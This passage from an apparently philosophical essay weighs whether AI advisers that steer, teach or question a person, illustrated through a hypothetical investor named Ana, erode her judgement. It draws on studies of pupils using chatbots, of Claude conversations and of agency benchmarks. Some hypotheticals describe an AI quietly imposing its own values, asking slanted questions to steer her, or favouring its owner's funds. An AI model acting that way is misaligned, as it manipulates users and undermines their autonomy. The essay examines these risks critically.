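McCord gives a similar reading of the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could gather all the knowledge scattered among individuals. McCord argues that even an AI couldn't gather it all, because much of it doesn't exist until people act. Ana may not know whether she would enjoy owning part of a business until she owns part of one, and an AI can't collect that fact about her before it exists.

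His second argument is about who decides what counts as a mistake:

1. The engine steers people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias.
2. To do this, it has to sort a person's choices into those that show a bias and those that show what she cares about.
3. So the engine sets the standard by which it corrects her.
4. Following that standard feels to her like becoming more rational, so she gradually adopts it.
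5. So in time she judges her life by the engine's standards and believes they are her own.

Suppose Ana plans on Monday to save 500 on Friday, and on Friday she spends it on dinner with her sister. An engine that looks for present bias will treat the dinner as a lapse. But she may have been wrong on Monday, when she was busy and forgot how much she enjoys her sister's company. Her spending records fit both explanations. If the engine steers her for ten years towards saving, she may come to see such dinners as lapses too. Her control gap would then be close to 100 points, because she would always want what the engine recommends.

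### What Sunstein could say in reply

The first premise of the ratchet is too strong if it covers every choice, because few people improve their judgement by comparing refrigerators. If an engine handles that choice, Ana has more time to think about whether to change jobs, and her judgement might improve overall. This reply works better for shopping than for the venture, which is the kind of decision Mill thought people should practise on.

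Sunstein could also argue that an engine can't take away practice in choosing that people weren't getting. Mill complained that people who follow custom make no real choice, and many people today choose a pension by copying a colleague or believing an advert. McCord could accept this and still worry about everyone else. He expects people who already deliberate habitually to use engines as tools, and people who don't to hand over their judgement, which would widen an inequality that nobody measures.

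Sunstein could reply to the second argument that the engine should show Ana both explanations of the dinner and ask her which is right. That is a good answer in the first year, but by the tenth, someone used to deferring may say "whichever you think", and the engine will again be setting the standard.

Suppose, using made-up figures, that Ana makes ten significant financial decisions a year and the engine is right about 90% of them. She is right about 70% at first. Over ten years, her accuracy rises steadily to 80% if she decides for herself and falls to 50% if she always defers. Deferring gets 90 of the 100 decisions right, compared with about 75 if she decides alone. Her lost accuracy matters only when she has to decide without the engine, where she is now 30 percentage points less accurate than she could have been. It would take about 50 such decisions for her extra mistakes to cancel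 out the 15 or so additional right answers she got by deferring.

So if a good engine is nearly always available, deferring comes out ahead on the count, and anyone who still prefers practice has to value judgement for its own sake, as Mill did. But the count gives every decision equal weight, and one of them, whether to go on trusting the engine, could matter more than the other 49. If the company that runs the engine changes hands and starts to favour its own funds, Ana has to notice. McCord points out that people who have learned to defer to a good engine are the easiest targets for a bad one.

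### Training a skill

Besides steering Ana or leaving her alone, an AI can teach her. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), in *Nudging and Boosting*, distinguish nudges, which aim to change people's behaviour, from "boosts", which aim to improve their competence to choose. A nudge towards saving might enrol workers in a plan automatically and rely on their inertia to keep them there. A boost might teach them a few simple rules about money. Boosts need people's cooperation, so they are hard to carry out secretly, and people can refuse them.

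A practical way to tell a nudge from a boost is to remove the intervention. If people go back to what they did before, it was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. In one experiment that Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe, a computer tutorial taught people to turn probabilities into counts, and they were just as good at it 15 weeks later. In another, owners of very small businesses learned rules of thumb, such as keeping business and household money in separate drawers, and their financial practices improved more than those of owners who took a standard accounting course.

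Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff don't claim that a savings boost would raise savings more than automatic enrolment does, and it might well raise them less. Boosts and nudges also overlap. Sunstein has written that some of the best nudges are boosts, meaning warnings and labels that help people deliberate. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff class most of these as short-term boosts, which help with the problem at hand but leave no lasting skill.

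Telling Ana that "nine in ten ventures like this lose everything" is a short-term boost. A long-term boost would have to start earlier, say a year before she meets the founder. The AI offers her the pitches of 40 ventures from years ago. She writes down the chance she would have given each one and then finds out what happened. If she gave them an average chance of 50% and only four survived, she learns that pitches make her too hopeful. The AI also teaches her to ask how many similar ventures have lasted and whether the customers are independent of the founder.

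Turning probabilities into counts would also protect her from the AI. If it tells her that a venture failed a test, she will ask how many sound ventures also fail it, and work out for herself how worried to be.

When the founder's offer arrives, Ana makes her own estimate before the AI gives its forecast. If she says 30% and the AI says 10%, they can compare reasons. The boost is meant to help her judge the venture, not to keep her out of it, so if she still invests, that does not mean the boost failed.

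Some of the measures that an AI could impose on Ana are also skills she can learn. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 12 self-control strategies, including waiting before a purchase, which found that they reduced spending and increased saving. If Ana has learned to set herself a two-day wait, she can still use it at a bank where the AI has no influence.

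Boosts have limits. If she met the founder yesterday and the venture closes tomorrow, she has no time for a course. Practice won't show her the bank statements that contradict the accounts, so the AI should give her those. A lesson can also contain an opinion. "Never invest more than a tenth of your savings" is advice about how much risk to take, though it sounds like a skill.

### An AI that asks questions

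Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people now face so many complicated choices that those who refuse AI help may become ineffective. But those who accept it may find that their priorities no longer come from themselves, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes AI that, like Socrates, asks questions to help people examine their own views, without steering them towards an answer chosen in advance.

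Sunstein argues that some steering is unavoidable. Koralus replies that many arrangements lead to much the same choices, and that an arrangement nobody planned is different from one that somebody designed to change behaviour. He notes that many old cities have a layout that no planner drew up. This reply is weaker for an AI that writes each screen Ana sees, because the AI does plan the layout.

The AI might ask Ana what would have to happen for the venture to pay 15 times her money, and how she would live if it paid nothing. She would do the thinking herself, and she might find a reason that the AI had missed. But questions can also steer her. For example, "How would you explain this to your sister if it failed?" uses guilt to put pressure on her. An AI that wanted Ana to back out could ask only about failure, so it should ask her equally hard questions when she is about to do what it would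 prefer.

Ana might also just want the answer. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) suggests letting users choose between a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. Ana could choose a concierge for refrigerators and a coach for investments. However, a person who most needs a coach may be the least likely to choose one.

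### Pupils who practised with AI

The clearest evidence that AI help can weaken later performance comes from schools. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school pupils. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, states that the school was in Turkey and the sessions covered about 15% of the maths curriculum in each of three year groups.

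In each session, the pupils reviewed material they had already studied. They first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook. Some were also randomly assigned "GPT Base", a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others "GPT Tutor", which used the same model with teachers' input and instructions meant to protect learning. Everyone then took an exam without help. The table compares both groups with pupils who never had AI.

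| Group | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | About the same |

Pupils with GPT Base often asked for the solution and copied it, while those with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried the problem themselves. The GPT Base pupils did not think they had learned less or would do worse in the exam, so asking people whether AI is weakening their judgement may not reveal much.

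This supports McCord's ratchet in one respect, because good answers during practice hid a loss that appeared only when the AI was removed. It also suggests that design can prevent most of the loss. But GPT Tutor's pupils did more than twice as well in practice and no better in the exam, so even a carefully designed AI tutor may not improve how pupils perform without it.

Maths practice also differs greatly from Ana's situation. The pupils were still acquiring a skill, whereas she would be losing one she already had. Exam questions have right answers, but the right investment for Ana depends partly on what she values. The sessions were also only a small part of one school course, while Ana's case spans twenty years.

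### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, including researchers at Anthropic, used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million everyday conversations with Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, lead her to leave value judgements to the AI, or lead her to act against her own values.

Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Some users repeatedly asked the AI what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word. A few later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

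Users also gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk than to others. A developer that trained an assistant on such ratings could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse. The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. The kind of people who leave ratings may have changed, for example.

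The study doesn't test McCord's main claim, because it deliberately measures outcomes rather than abilities. Sharma and colleagues do not count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered. On their definition, neither is Ana if she has forgotten how to assess an investment but always receives accurate advice that fits her values, though McCord would say that she had lost her freedom. The team also saw each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over time.

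### Whether assistants leave decisions to users

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested assistants rather than users in *HumanAgencyBench*. They gave 25 language models 3,000 requests from simulated users and had another model score the replies on six kinds of behaviour that support human agency.

One of the six behaviours tested was leaving important decisions to the user. In each test, a user asks the model to make a major life decision for them and says they will act on its answer. Early versions were too easy because the models always declined, so the researchers added reasons to comply, such as the user's stress. Across all six behaviours, the models' support for users' agency was low to moderate and varied a good deal between developers.

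Another set of tests concerns who decides what counts as a bias. A simulated user who cares about something odd, such as palindromes, must choose between that and an ordinary benefit such as money. A good reply helps the user act on the odd value rather than steering them towards the money. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on these tests, so an assistant can be careful to leave decisions to people and still treat an unusual value as a mistake.

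The researchers assume that today's models should not make major decisions for people in a single reply. That is sensible while the models are unreliable and know little about the user, but these reasons would be weaker for an AI that had known Ana for ten years and was nearly always right. A high score also doesn't show that users make better decisions. An assistant that answers "only you can decide that" leaves the decision with Ana but teaches her nothing about ventures.

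None of these studies measures how years of well-meant intervention affect people's judgement. Anderson and colleagues note that single-session tests tend to miss gradual harms such as growing reliance. A direct test would randomly assign people to an AI that steers them, one that teaches them, or neither. After several years, everyone would make real decisions alone. The researchers would also have to record what people cared about at the start, so that they could tell whether someone had lost her judgement or had taken on the AI's values. Until somebody runs such a trial, McCord's ratchet is a plausible prediction with some support from classrooms.

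### Room for mistakes

If people learn partly from their mistakes, an AI may have reason to intervene less. Suppose Ana, at 22, lost 500 that she had invested in a friend's food stall because she never asked to see the accounts, and she has asked to see them before every investment since. An AI that talked her out of investing in the stall would have saved her the 500, but she might not have formed the habit of checking.

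People don't learn from every mistake, though. Someone who picks a poor pension at 25 may not find out until she is 65. People can also learn the wrong lesson from luck. If ten people like Ana each put their savings into a venture with a 90% chance of failure, on average one of them will succeed and may conclude that forecasts can be ignored. The AI can help by going over the decision with the person afterwards, whether it turned out well or badly.

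This reason also counts against some interventions more than others. An override or a steep fee stops Ana from acting on her judgement, and a ready-made answer saves her from using it. Telling her a fact she lacks leaves her free to do both. If an AI knew the accounts were false and kept quiet so that she would learn from the loss, it would be teaching her a lesson she hadn't asked for, which is itself paternalistic. It would do better to ask for her view first and then tell her what it knows before the money is transferred.

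A lesson is valuable mostly because it improves later choices. Suppose a bad investment teaches Ana enough to raise the return on each of her next 40 investments, of about 5,000 each, by two percentage points. The lesson is worth about 4,000. That would justify letting her lose 500 but not 200,000. If she lost everything, she might have no money for the next 40 investments, and in the extreme case, a choice that kills someone leaves them no later choices to improve.

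Irreversible harm therefore removes this reason for holding back. It doesn't by itself justify an override, because Ana's claim to run her own life never depended only on what she would learn. An AI could also interpret "irreversible" very broadly. Having a child can't be undone, and neither can turning down a venture that then closes. If the AI took over every decision with permanent effects, Ana could practise her judgement only on minor decisions, such as choosing a phone contract.

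A better approach is to give her as much practice as possible on decisions where a mistake would lose little money. If ten of her 100 financial decisions involve most of the money, she could rely heavily on the engine's advice for those and make the other 90 alone. On the earlier figures, she would make 13 or 14 extra mistakes over ten years, all of them small. The skill might not carry over to the big decisions, because choosing a phone contract teaches little about judging a founder. A trial investment of 5,000 in the same venture would teach her more, if the founder allowed it.

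The town has less room to learn this way. Residents can experiment with bus routes or the library's opening hours and reverse what doesn't work. But if they remove the flood defences and the river rises, people will drown, including some who voted to keep the defences, though the survivors may vote more carefully next time.
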